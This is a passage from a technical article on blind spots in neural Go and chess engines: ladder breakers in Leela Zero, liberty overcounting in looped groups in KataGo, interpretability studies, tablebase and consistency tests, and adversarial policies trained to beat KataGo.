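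The network did not make up for this by recognising the breaker before the search reached it. The search stopped about halfway, with Q16 only seven lines above the last black stone, because the network scored that position as 79% for White. According to xela, these networks were good enough to discard moves quickly but not good enough to notice the ladder breaker. The smaller network 57 rejected G4 after a little over 500 playouts, because its policy let the search read further.

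The networks changed similarly in the position where Black has to decide whether to run from a working ladder. Network 45 failed again, giving running a policy of 60% and 1,977 of its 2,000 playouts. Networks 57, 91 and 116 searched the ladder to the end and rejected running after 66, 189 and 64 playouts. Networks 157 and 173 needed only 14 and 29 playouts, because they gave running a policy of 1% and 5% and could evaluate the position after a few steps. Network 258 didn't search the move at all.

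Once Black had started running, a network often gave its highest policy to continuing, even if it had given the first escape move a low policy. xela suggests that this may come from self-play. Strong networks rarely start running from a working ladder, so in most self-play games where Black has started, continuing is correct. A network can learn that pattern without learning to check for a ladder breaker.

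### How far a network can see

A natural explanation for the early failures is that small networks could not see across the board. Each convolution carries information only one point in every direction, including diagonally. Silver and colleagues describe a network that begins with one such layer and continues with blocks that contain two each. Leela Zero copied this design. After *B* blocks, the numbers at a point can therefore depend on stones up to

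$$r = 2B + 1$$

points away. The reach is 11 points for 5 blocks, 13 for 6, 21 for 10, 31 for 15, 41 for 20 and 81 for 40. Opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart, so five blocks can't span it and ten can.

In the broken ladder, Q16 is nine columns and twelve rows from G4, so a network's convolutions must reach twelve points to connect them. Those of the two 5-block networks reach only eleven, so convolutions alone could not adjust the policy for G4 to the breaker. Search could still help by playing the ladder out until its front came within range of the breaker.

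The breaker is within reach of networks with six or more blocks. Network 91 could connect Q16 to G4, and networks 116, 157 and 173 could do so with many layers to spare, but their policies hardly differed between the working and broken ladders. Network 116 also misjudged the position with the breaker seven lines away, well within its reach of 21. A short reach may therefore have contributed to the smallest networks' failures, but it doesn't explain those of the larger networks.

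Even a 5-block network has some access to the whole board. The output parts of AlphaGo Zero's network, called heads, contain fully connected layers, in which every output can depend on every point. The policy head uses a single such layer to turn two grids of numbers into the probabilities of all moves. This layer could learn to lower the probability of G4 whenever a black stone is on Q16, but it only adds up contributions with fixed weights, so it would do this whether or not there was a ladder at G4. The value head has one more layer between its input and the final score, which lets it take some combinations into account, but it starts from a single grid. Neither head is well suited to computing the result of a ladder from scratch.

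To judge a ladder without search, a network has to find the first stone along a diagonal and work out which player it helps. In the discussion that MikeKyle started, moha suggested that some layers might pass along which stone is nearest on each diagonal, and later layers might compare neighbouring diagonals. This method is hard to learn through training because it is useful only once many layers work together. A network with enough reach can represent such a rule but is not guaranteed to learn it.

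*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) compares a purely convolutional network with one that also contains transformer layers, like those in Leela's newer chess networks. It reports that the mixed network was better at using information from the whole board, including when predicting the results of ladders, even though the convolutional network had ten blocks, enough to span the board.

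Network 258 was larger than the others and came later in training, so xela's test doesn't show which of the two made the difference. Finding out would require comparing networks of different sizes trained on the same games.

### A blind spot in a later network

Network 258's correct answer also had a simpler possible explanation. The positions with the working and broken ladders differ in three corners of the board, not just in the breaker. Uberdude suggested that the network might have learned that a ladder towards the upper right fails when Black has stones in that corner, whether or not those stones lie in the ladder's path. He proposed moving the breaker one point at a time until it no longer broke the ladder, to see whether the network's answer changed and how sharply.

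This would have been a good control, and xela agreed to try it. But the thread ends with the broken ladder, and nobody there reports running the control.

Another participant, Dave Sigaty, found evidence that the later networks still had trouble with ladders. He tested network 266 on the working ladder. After White's G4, he had Black play P15, which breaks the ladder because it lies in the path of White's stones. White then has to respond to the threat of Black's escape, for instance by capturing the F4 stone at once.

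At first, the search switched between this capture and Q14, a local reply to Black's stone that doesn't restore the ladder. By about 100,000 playouts it had settled on Q14, which it still ranked first after 1.3 million. Only three playouts had followed Q14 with Black's escape from the ladder. When Sigaty played the escape himself, White's win rate dropped within 2,000 playouts.

The error therefore lay mainly in where the network directed the search. Network 266 could evaluate the result correctly once the search reached it, but its policy gave almost no probability to Black running. More playouts made the choice worse before they could improve it, because the search kept collecting favourable scores from lines in which Black did not run. KataGo, which receives ladder information as an input, handled the position in 252 playouts with a 15-block network, and only three of those playouts went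 to Q14.

This also weakens the case that the large networks could recognize any ladder immediately. Network 258 had detected black stones on Q16 and R17, while network 266 failed to account for a newly placed breaker on P15. But these are different networks with different tasks. Network 258 had to choose whether to start a ladder, and network 266 had to predict an escape from one. A single position can't show whether network 266 failed to detect the breaker or detected it without connecting it to Black's escape.

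### One channel for ladder breakers

Three years after the forum test, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examined how a 40-block Leela Zero network detects ladder breakers. Without using search, the study recorded the network's policy output for continuing a ladder on 50 pairs of boards, where only one board in each pair had a breaker. The pairs differed in the ladder's starting point, its initial length and the breaker's position.

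In Du's paired positions, the network gave the next ladder move a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. This comes closer to the missing control than xela's positions do, because each pair was built around the breaker. The network clearly responded to the breaker in many places, so it had not just memorised one corner.

Du then looked for the parts of the network responsible. Each block of this network produces 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. The method, activation patching, involves running the network on a board without a breaker but replacing some of its internal numbers with those from the matching board with a breaker. If the policy then drops as though a breaker were present, the replaced numbers carry the relevant information. Du measured the effect as

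$$E = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{without}}}{L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{without}}}$$

where *L* is the logarithm of the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means that the replacement changed nothing, and 100% means that it had the same effect as the breaker itself.

Replacing only channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%. Applied to the averages above, this effect lowers the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%, although the board still has no breaker. The replacement covers 1,805 numbers, in five 19-by-19 grids. Replacing the next most important channel, 244, in the same way had an effect of only 15.7%.

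The signal also appears about as early as it can. In one of Du's examples, the breaker is so far from the ladder that information needs at least four blocks to travel between them, and channel 118 differs strongly between the two boards by the fifth block. The network therefore doesn't need 40 blocks to detect a breaker at that distance. This is further evidence that the 10-, 15- and 20-block networks were deep enough for the task but had not learned to do it reliably.

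Du also found that the fully connected layer in the 40-block network's policy head does little more than copy each point's numbers to the corresponding move. Except for the pass move, this layer hardly combines information from different parts of the board, which the network does in its convolutions.

Channel 118 isn't a complete ladder detector, however. When Du moved one of the attacking stones to remove the ladder, the channel's values stayed almost the same, but the policy changed completely. The channel seems to signal that a stone is on a certain diagonal, and other parts of the network must determine whether that matters.

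Those other parts are much less compact. Du identified 154 combinations of block and channel that help produce the signal in channel 118, but these accounted for only about 40% of its effect. After the first few blocks, the information spreads through much of the network. The study found a narrow point that most of the information passes through but did not work out the full calculation on either side.

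The main result covers only ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. A convolutional network has to learn each direction separately. Two of Du's collaborators found what appear to be similar early signals for the other directions. The boards contained only the simplest kind of breaker, a single stone. The study measured the policy rather than the value or the moves a full search would choose.

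Du used only ladders that already had one of two lengths on the board, because the network judged shorter or longer ones much less well. A person who knows the rule doesn't have this problem, because every step is the same. The difference fits Facebook's suggestion that networks learn each ladder length separately. Du attributes the weakness to the network seeing very few long ladders in training, since players almost never play them out in real games.

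## Miscounted liberties and eyes in large and looped groups

Like the outcome of a ladder, the safety of a large group can depend on widely separated points, because the group's liberties and eyes may lie anywhere along its length. A human can count them by tracing the group, but networks that beat every professional sometimes miscount them, even when the opponent can capture the group on the next move.

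### Counting with and without a list

A few lines of code can count the liberties of any group. The program starts at one stone and keeps two lists, one of the group's stones and one of the empty points next to them. It checks the four neighbours of each stone in the first list, adding any new stone of the same colour to that list and any new empty point to the second. Once it has checked every stone, the length of the second list is the number of liberties. The shape of the group doesn't matter, because the lists keep the program from counting anything twice.

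A convolutional network has no such lists, and because it has a fixed number of layers, it cannot repeat a step until the count is finished. Each layer only combines a point with its near neighbours. In a comment under the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu, KataGo's author, compares this to the game of telephone. Training also adjusts each layer separately, so a network that counts by passing numbers along a group has to learn the same step dozens of times.

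Wu describes a simple method that a network could learn for counting a group's liberties. Each stone passes a running total to its neighbours in the group. If a stone receives a total of 3 from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes 4 to the west. This gives the right answer for a group that branches like a tree, because every branch comes to an end.

Wu points out that programmers make a similar mistake when they leave out the list of visited places. Their code is shorter and works on trees, but it fails when a path leads back to its start.

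### Large groups in Leela Zero

Leela Zero had trouble counting liberties even in groups without a loop. Its volunteers reported problems on GitHub, where issue 877 contains positions in which the network fails to detect that a large group is in atari (one liberty left), or that a move would put it in atari. Wu thinks such positions suggest that the networks learned many rules of thumb that nearly always work, instead of a general method of counting. He found that networks count the liberties of small groups well but have trouble with large ones, often those with arms sticking out like the spines of a sea urchin.

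In these errors, unlike the ladder errors, the decisive capture is only one or two plies away, so any search that tries the move will find it. But a network that evaluates a group as safe is unlikely to give the capturing move a high probability, so the search may hardly try it. The thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* describes a game in which Leela Zero's network 203 put its winning chances as high as 90% but missed the danger of filling one of its own liberties. Leela Zero still missed it when the poster raised the search to 10,000 playouts.

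Players had an early explanation for similar errors in older programs. In January 2018, Uberdude recalled in *Leela Zero Stuck* that Zen and Crazy Stone had struggled with the life and death of big groups after their developers added neural networks. People had suggested that the group's two eyes were too far apart for the network's layers to carry information between them.

That explanation works for shallow networks. In deeper ones, the distance along the group can still be a problem, because a count has to follow the stones and a winding group can be much longer than the board is wide. A network can therefore have enough layers to connect two points in a straight line but too few to pass a count between them along the group.

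KataGo's developers avoided much of this problem by giving the network liberty counts computed by a conventional program. According to Wu's paper on KataGo, these inputs mark stones with one, two or three liberties. The network no longer has to work out whether a group is in atari, but it must still evaluate eyes and groups with more than three liberties. KataGo could therefore still misjudge a large group several moves before its capture.

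### The same liberty counted twice

The best-known error of this kind involves cyclic groups, which are connected groups of stones that form a closed loop. Wu hypothesizes that the engine's running count of liberties has no endpoint in such a group, so it continues around the loop and adds the same liberties again. The engine would then greatly overestimate the group's safety.

The diagram shows an example from the middle of a board. X is a black stone, O is a white stone and dots are empty points. The white stones outside belong to safe groups.

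```
13  O O O O . O O O O
12  O X X X X X X X O
11  O X O O O O O X O
10  . X O . O . O X .
 9  O X O O O O O X O
 8  O X X X X X X X O
 7  O O O O . O O O O
    D E F G H J K L M
```

Black's 20 stones form a loop with four liberties, at H13, M10, H7 and D10. Each liberty touches a different black stone, and each of these four stones is five steps from the next around the loop.

Let *L<sub>i</sub>* be the number of liberties next to stone *i*. In each round, stone *i* sends its neighbour *j* the total

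$$m_{i\to j}(t+1)=L_i+\sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i}(t)$$

where the sum covers the messages that stone *i* received from its other neighbours in the group. All messages start at zero. To estimate the liberties of the whole group, a stone adds its own liberties to all the totals it has received.

After *t* rounds, the stone on H12 has added up the liberties of *t* stones in each direction. It has one liberty of its own and gains two more every five rounds, so its estimate is

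$$c(t)=1+2\left\lfloor \frac{t}{5}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Now suppose that the black stone on L12 were white. This breaks the loop at a corner but leaves the other 19 black stones connected, with the same four liberties. The white stones inside remain surrounded. The table compares the estimates at H12.

| Rounds | Complete loop | Loop broken at L12 | Correct count |
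|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 15 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | 17 | 4 | 4 |

In the broken loop, the estimate reaches 4 and stays there, but in the complete loop it passes the correct value and keeps growing. After 10 rounds, the liberty at H7 has reached H12 from both sides, and after 20 rounds, H12's own liberty has returned to it from both directions.

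An overcount like this can reverse the predicted result of a capturing race. If the white stones outside had no eyes and only six liberties, White would win the race, because White would need four moves to capture and Black would need six. But if the black group were estimated to have nine liberties, Black would appear to be winning.

No real network follows this arithmetic exactly. According to Wu, small loops, like the ring of stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers are enough to recognise them and they appear in nearly every game. He estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the news. A network would have to track where each liberty came from to handle such loops correctly, which would use more of its capacity and almost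 never change the result of a training game.

### The evidence for the hypothesis

Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. The error consistently disappeared when he broke the loop, even if the stones inside remained surrounded, as in the example above. It also made no difference whether most of the liberties lay outside the loop or were shared with the group inside.

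A commenter on LessWrong doubted that the loop fully explained the miscounting, since KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group. Wu answered that this supports his explanation, because KataGo handles interior liberties well when there is no large loop.

Wu gave more detail in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek. KataGo estimates who will own each point at the end of the game, so a tester can see which groups it predicts will survive and how this changes after each edit to the position. Closing the loop with an added connection caused the big error, but surrounding another group did not. Wu had also trained smaller networks, with too few layers to carry information across the board, and watched how far the effect of an eye spread along a group. Beyond a certain distance from the eye, they no longer predicted that stones in the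 same group were definitely alive.

This last experiment supports the idea that networks pass information about eyes along a group, but it doesn't show that they count the same eye twice. RobertJasiek objected that Wu was guessing at the contents of a black box. Wu agreed that his explanation was "definitely" not proven, and on LessWrong he said he was more than 70% confident that it is broadly right.

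A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One*, a discussion on another Go forum, noticed that KataGo also makes the opposite mistake. It sometimes plays elsewhere or starts a complicated fight when it could just kill the opponent's looped group. Another participant replied that errors in both directions are normal when a network hasn't learned a concept, as with ladders. Wu's hypothesis can explain both mistakes with a single bias, because if KataGo overestimates the safety of looped groups, it will fail to defend its own and to attack its opponent's.

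The role of convolution is less certain. Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer, which can connect distant points in a single step, would do better. The research organisation FAR AI tested this by training a Go engine with a transformer in place of the convolutional network. Its paper *Adversarial policies in Go* estimates that the engine was just short of superhuman strength with 32,768 visits per move, and reports that it remained vulnerable to an attack using looped groups. Convolution, which passes numbers between neighbouring points, therefore can't be the only cause. The result fits better with the other half of Wu's explanation, that self-play contains too few large loops to teach a network the correct rule, so a transformer could also learn a shortcut that works on nearly all groups.

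### Why eyes make a cleaner test

Wu expects networks to overcount eyes in the same way, and recommends that researchers study eyes first. One reason is that a strong player needs to know how many moves the opponent needs to capture a group, which can differ from the group's number of liberties. If a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye, and the opponent can't safely fill the other without first making a connection, the opponent needs three moves, so the group has three "fighting liberties". This number can change with the purpose of the fight, and sometimes it isn't a whole number. A researcher who looks for a plain liberty count inside a network may therefore find something else, even if the network is working well.

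The effect of extra liberties also depends on the surroundings. In the diagram, the white group inside the loop has two eyes, at G10 and J10, and the white groups outside are safe. The black group has no eyes, so it is dead however many liberties it has. A network that counted 17 liberties instead of four might still evaluate the group as dead, and no one would notice the error.

Eyes don't have this problem, because a player only needs to count to two, and a group with two or more eyes is safe whatever surrounds it. Suppose the black loop had a single eye. The group would still be dead. But in the counting method above, the eye would reach the stone on the opposite side of the loop from both directions after ten rounds and be counted twice, so the network would predict that the group lives.

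Even a test with eyes must account for loops, because they change which points count as eyes. Players call a point a false eye if the stones around it belong to separate groups, so that the opponent can threaten one group and force its owner to fill the point. *False eyes and snakes* explains that an apparently false eye may be real if the stones around it connect by a detour. A looped group can form this detour and live with two apparently false eyes, a shape known as a two-headed dragon. A network that evaluates a looped group as alive might therefore be right, so a fair test has to include both living and dead loops.

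### What players knew before the attack

On 30 November 2022, an update to the first post of *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One* (2022) announced a new version of a paper by researchers who had trained an adversary against KataGo. The new adversary won by luring KataGo into making a looped group and then capturing it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues say in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that they learned of the weakness only after training this adversary.

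Wu did know of it. On 18 December 2022, he wrote in the thread *Ars Technica article about go* (2022) that he had tested ELF and Leela Zero "a couple years ago" and that both had a lot of trouble with cyclic groups. He said players had already found that networks of this type often misjudged two-headed dragons. In early 2023, in the thread RobertJasiek started, he dated his tests to 2020 or 2021, around the time the weakness was first found.

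Wu has also said that four independently trained agents made the same error. They appear to be KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another open-source copy of DeepMind's method. He was unsure about MiniGo in the forum thread, but on LessWrong he includes it without reservation and says he examined each network's policy and value by hand and found them all badly wrong.

Wu posted these recollections after the attack had become public, and they give no positions or scores from the original tests. But he had no obvious reason to invent the tests, and later results support them. Wang and colleagues' adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won some games against Leela Zero and ELF with looped groups. The weakness is unlikely to be an accident in one network, since several engines share it. But these results can't separate the effects of convolution and self-play, because all four engines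 used both.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it to practise and analyse games. Although the error was already known, to the best of Wang and colleagues' knowledge nobody had exploited it before or known that a player could do so consistently. A looped group of doubtful safety hardly ever arises by chance, so a player would have to create one against an engine that was playing well everywhere else. Wu described the adversary as the first automated attempt to play for such positions.

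Before the attack became public, players had no method for making the loop and no reason to think it was worth trying. Lack of skill doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In the thread that RobertJasiek started, another member mentions that a 5-kyu player, an ordinary club amateur, had reported success with the method soon after the attack became public.

### Looking inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues also looked inside KataGo's network for the source of the error. They made pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which had a complete loop, and ran the network on them without search.

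In the first pair, which the researchers composed, changing the colours of two adjacent stones broke the loop. The score, the number of liberties, the best next moves and the life-or-death status of every group stayed the same. In the second, from a game that one of the researchers played against KataGo, they changed the colour of one stone, which altered the score by at most one point. The looped group was dead in both pairs, yet many versions of KataGo judged the complete and broken loops very differently. In a third pair, they moved one stone by one intersection, and the looped group was alive either way.

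These pairs provide a control that the ladder test on seven Leela Zero networks lacked. The correct evaluation barely changes within a pair, so a large change in the network's evaluation must come from the loop or from something that changes with it.

The researchers then compared the activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (grids with one number per board point) differed strongly between the complete and broken loops. In these channels, the difference covered the whole board, although only one or two stones had changed.

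The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the network with a later version, whose training had included looped groups, on the same position. The difference was weaker in the pair where the group was alive. It disappeared in a control pair where the loop was already broken and the researchers changed something irrelevant.

This is fairly clear evidence that the network processes complete loops differently, but not that it counts liberties more than once. The channels might register the loop itself or carry a mistaken judgement from an earlier layer. Their pattern fits the second possibility at least as well. A running count should vary along the group, whereas a judgement of who is winning could affect the whole board. The sign of the numbers in these channels also depended on whose turn it was. If the group is alive anyway, an error that makes it look safe should change the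 judgement less, which would explain the fainter difference in the third pair.

Wang and colleagues warn that layer 26 may not be the root cause. When they compared the ordinary network with the later version, the differences began to grow after about layer 11 and became pronounced around layers 21 and 22. They also did not replace the numbers in these channels, as Du did with Leela Zero's ladder-breaker channel, to see whether KataGo's judgement changed. This would show whether the channels contribute to the error. To test Wu's hypothesis directly, researchers would have to find a count in earlier layers that grows as it travels round the loop.

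### A position that requires no counting

Wang and colleagues also composed a position by hand to defeat KataGo. Black has several columns of stones that aren't yet connected, and White has a large group on the right. It is Black's turn. If Black connects all the columns, they surround the white group, and Black can capture it and win.

Black can do this with a simple rule. Neighbouring columns have two empty points between them, and Black needs only one to connect. Whenever White plays on one, Black plays on the other. If White plays elsewhere, Black connects any two groups that are still separate. White can't cut Black off if Black follows this rule, but a single missed reply lets White take both points. When KataGo plays this position against itself, it loses as Black 40% of the time.

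The researchers suggest that KataGo loses because it has to follow the rule without a mistake for a long time. The chance of surviving *n* threats with a probability *p* of error at each one is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With 30 threats per game, KataGo would lose about 40% of games even if its error rate were only 1.7% per threat.

Under the rule, Black can choose each reply by looking at a single gap, without knowing how many liberties the white group has or whether a group has two eyes. In a looped group, by contrast, KataGo can misjudge a position in a single evaluation, before it has to play any long sequence correctly.

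The explanation remains a conjecture, because the researchers don't report which replies KataGo missed or its estimated chance of winning beforehand. The position also looks nothing like one from a normal game, so unfamiliarity may contribute to the errors. An opponent would be very unlikely to reach it from an empty board. It may still have led to the attack that did work from an empty board, because the researchers credit their teammate Michael Dennis with a position of this kind that inspired the project.

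## What automated search found

People found most of the failures described so far by suspecting a weakness and setting up a position to test it. Automated methods depend less on such suspicions. The simplest compares an engine's moves with exact answers, which shows how often the engine gives up a win or a draw. Other programs search for positions that an engine misjudges, whether or not they could arise in a game. An adversary trained to win whole games also shows whether an opponent can exploit the failure.

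### Comparison with exact answers

A program can use endgame tablebases to grade millions of an engine's moves. Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on chess endings with three or four pieces, using every position in which the player to move could spoil the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so slow wins counted the same as quick ones.

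The study compared two networks from one training run, a weak one from near the start and the strongest available in May 2021. The table adds up each network's results across six kinds of four-piece ending, 20.6 million positions in all.

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 playouts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

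With three pieces left, the strong network made no mistakes when it used 400 playouts. The hardest positions for the network alone were draws with queen against rook, where it made mistakes 2% of the time. Search reduced that to 0.03% with 400 playouts and about 0.001% with 1,600.

In queen-versus-rook endings, the network was less accurate on positions whose distance from mate was uncommon. This fits the idea that self-play had given it little practice with such positions, but Haque and colleagues did not count how often they occurred in Leela's training games.

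A few mistakes came from the search itself. In one ending, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2 against Black's king on b1 and pawn on g7, and wins by pushing the pawn to d4. Leela's policy gave this move 35.6%, slightly more than the 34.8% it gave a king move that only draws. But the value output rated the king move higher, and searches of up to 1,600 playouts chose it. The search confirmed the win after about 2,200 playouts and chose the pawn move from 2,700 on. In another position, Leela needed about 12,000 playouts to find a winning move. A modern engine can run searches of this length in very little time.

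Sadmine and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Stockfish 15.1 as well as Leela, and included some five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish spoiled 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, slightly more than Leela. Stockfish did better in three-piece endings and most five-piece ones, and Leela did better in most four-piece ones. Queen against rook was again the hardest ending to draw, and Stockfish lost 9.6% of the drawn positions, about twice Leela's rate. The researchers set Stockfish to a rating of 2850. If they used the option that limits its strength, that option may have caused some of these mistakes.

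The same study looked for a pattern that a chess player would notice. Human players rarely miss a chance to take the pawn when Black has only a king and one pawn. When White had a queen and a rook, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions Stockfish misplayed and 57.5% of those it played correctly. These figures imply an error rate of about 0.39% when the pawn was under attack and 0.08% when it was not. Leela showed the opposite pattern in all eight endings tested, and Stockfish did in six. The result may reflect a quirk of one network in one ending, but hardly a general inability to find pawn captures.

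Go has no comparable tablebases for the full board, but an exact solver can handle late endings in which safe stones divide the board into small, separate areas. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to grade KataGo on 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endings. White wins each problem by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of them without search and 74% with 100 visits. On 126 easier positions, taken from perfectly played games, it scored 94% and 98%. In matches against the solver from these easier positions, KataGo kept the win 90.8% of the time with 500 visits.

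As Husna and Müller raised the search limit to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, only a move at K1 wins, but KataGo estimated every move's chance of winning at less than 40% and eventually spent nearly all its visits on a losing move at F11. In another, it chose a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It rated the winning and losing moves about equally, so further search had little basis for choosing between them. Many errors occurred in long corridors where several moves have nearly the same value, and KataGo often chose a simple capture worth slightly less.

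These puzzles depend on tiny differences that many competent players would also misjudge, so they are weak evidence of a blind spot. One result does distinguish a different training goal from a lack of skill. The solver can identify all the winning moves and the move that gains the most according to endgame theory. On one set of 345 positions, KataGo with 100 visits always chose a winning move, but chose the one that gains the most only 74% of the time. Its training mainly rewards winning, so it did little to teach KataGo the difference between two winning moves.

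### Searching for bad positions

Exact answers exist for only a small fraction of positions, so elsewhere a tester needs another way to prove the engine wrong. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, did this by adding stones that don't affect the outcome. If a Go engine evaluates a position correctly but changes its evaluation when a useless stone is added inside settled territory, the new evaluation must be wrong.

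They needed an automatic way to tell which stones were useless, so they used KataGo with 800 playouts as an examiner. Let *V* be the examiner's estimate of the winning chance, from 0 to 1, and *v* the tested engine's estimate. For an original position *s* and an altered position *s′*, the search for wrong scores looked for cases where

$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le 0.1,\quad |v(s)-V(s)|\le 0.15,\quad |v(s')-V(s')|\ge 0.5$$

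The engine therefore had to be about right before the change and badly wrong after it. Each added stone also had to be worth no more than a pass. The examiner might make the same mistake as the engine, so the researchers told the examiner the best move from the original position and made it consider that move. They also used a similar test to look for altered positions in which the engine chose a losing move.

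They searched 99 games played by AlphaGo programs and by professionals, adding at most two stones. The table shows the share of games in which they found at least one failure when the engines used no search.

| Engine | Badly wrong score | Losing move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 97% |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 97% |
| CGI | 100% | 96% |

These rates count a game if even one of its altered positions, about 600,000 in an average game, caused a failure. The program tested an average of about 128,000 positions per game to make KataGo's network choose a losing move. The results show that almost every game has a failure among its altered positions, but they don't show that a random useless stone is likely to cause one.

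Failures were harder to find when KataGo searched ahead. With 50 playouts, it still gave a badly wrong score in 58% of the 19 games used for this test and chose a losing move in 68%. In one example, Black can kill a large white group but saves four of its own stones instead.

Lan and colleagues asked three amateurs, from 2-kyu to 5-dan, to check 100 of the examples. In 90% of cases, the players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless, and they accepted the rest after some discussion. When the engine had played without search, the players recognised every losing move as wrong once they saw the move it had played before the stones were added. When the engine had used search, they recognised 70%, because the remaining mistakes were subtler.

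Some of these failures came from an unfamiliar game history rather than the position itself. The networks also receive the most recent moves as input, and the added stones replaced the real last move. In the example above, KataGo's network found the right move when the researchers gave it White's real last move. Averaging the policy over two move orders reduced the success rate against KataGo's network from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

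Wang and colleagues object that the history is unrealistic, because in it KataGo has just chosen a seemingly pointless move. An attacker who could force an opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to steer an engine into these positions.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested the chess engine Leela without an examiner, by giving it pairs of positions that must have the same value and measuring how far its scores differed. For example, a position without pawns or castling keeps its value when the board is rotated. The value also stays the same when the colours and the player to move are swapped, or when a player makes the only legal move. Playing the best move should not change the value either.

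The table shows how often Leela's scores differed by more than a given amount after a search of 400 positions. Scores run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

| Change | Source of positions | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 random positions | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 from master games | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 from master games | 0.05% | 0.01% |
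| Swap the colours | 400,000 from master games | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move to e8. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because White could force mate. A fresh search one ply later exposed the blunder, so the most likely cause is that the first search was too short. Searching eight times as many positions, however, cut the number of inconsistencies after recommended moves by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

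Fluri and colleagues then replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm. It started from 1,000 random boards without pawns, kept those where Leela's evaluation changed most when the board was rotated by 180 degrees, and produced new boards by exchanging and moving pieces. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, three runs of the algorithm found differences above 0.75 on 0.08% to 0.2% of boards, compared with 0.01% for random sampling.

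Stockfish 15.1 was inconsistent too. The version with hand-written rules was less inconsistent than the one with a neural network, probably because it searched more positions. It had to search about 50 times as many to match Leela's strength. When the researchers had both versions search the same number of positions, the hand-written version was about as inconsistent as the other or worse.

The objection to artificial positions applies fully to the random boards, but not to the positions from master games. A more basic limit is that the test misses consistent errors, so an engine that scores a fortress as a win in every orientation passes. When two scores differ, the test shows that at least one is wrong but not which, and the failures do not form a class that a player could recognise or avoid. The test is therefore better at exposing calculation errors than at exposing the kind of blind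 spot that experts had found.

### Training an opponent

A trained adversary has to reach its victim's weak positions by playing legal moves. Researchers describe how much an opponent can gain in this way as exploitability. For an engine *π* in a two-player game, it is

$$\max_{\pi'} u(\pi',\pi)-v^*$$

where *u* is the average result that an opponent *π′* achieves against the engine, and *v\** is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. A perfect engine has an exploitability of zero. Go has far too many positions for anyone to compute the maximum, but any opponent that wins more than perfect play would allow gives a lower bound.

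In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues estimated how exploitable a program is by training an opponent against it. They used search and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the results of its games. In small games, where the exact answer is known, the estimate converged to it. In Go, their program learned to beat DeepMind's copy of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits per move. AlphaZero's strength at that setting is uncertain because the copy is private and had not played people. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through several chains of ratings that linked it to other programs, and their estimates range from the level of a top-300 human player to slightly above the best.

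The researchers attacked KataGo, which anyone can download and test. They trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, which learned nothing during the attack. The adversary learned only from its own turns, since copying KataGo's moves would merely have made it a better ordinary player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it.

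The search also had to change. A normal engine searches as if its opponent evaluated positions the same way it does, so it rejects a trap that has an obvious answer. The adversary used its own network for its own moves, but at KataGo's turns it sampled a move from KataGo's policy. In such a search, a trap scores well if KataGo's policy rarely picks the obvious answer. This model leaves out KataGo's own search, so it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo looks ahead. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns, but the computation required rises in proportion to the number of visits KataGo uses.

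A program that starts with random moves would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn very little, so the researchers used a curriculum. The adversary first played an early version of KataGo and moved on to a later one when it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest version playing without search, they gave KataGo more and more visits. The adversary could also learn from lost games, because KataGo's training method teaches a network to predict things besides the winner, such as who will own each point.

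### The passing trick

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Although it had not learned to play well, it won by taking one corner, scattering a few hopeless stones through KataGo's much larger territory, and waiting for KataGo to pass.

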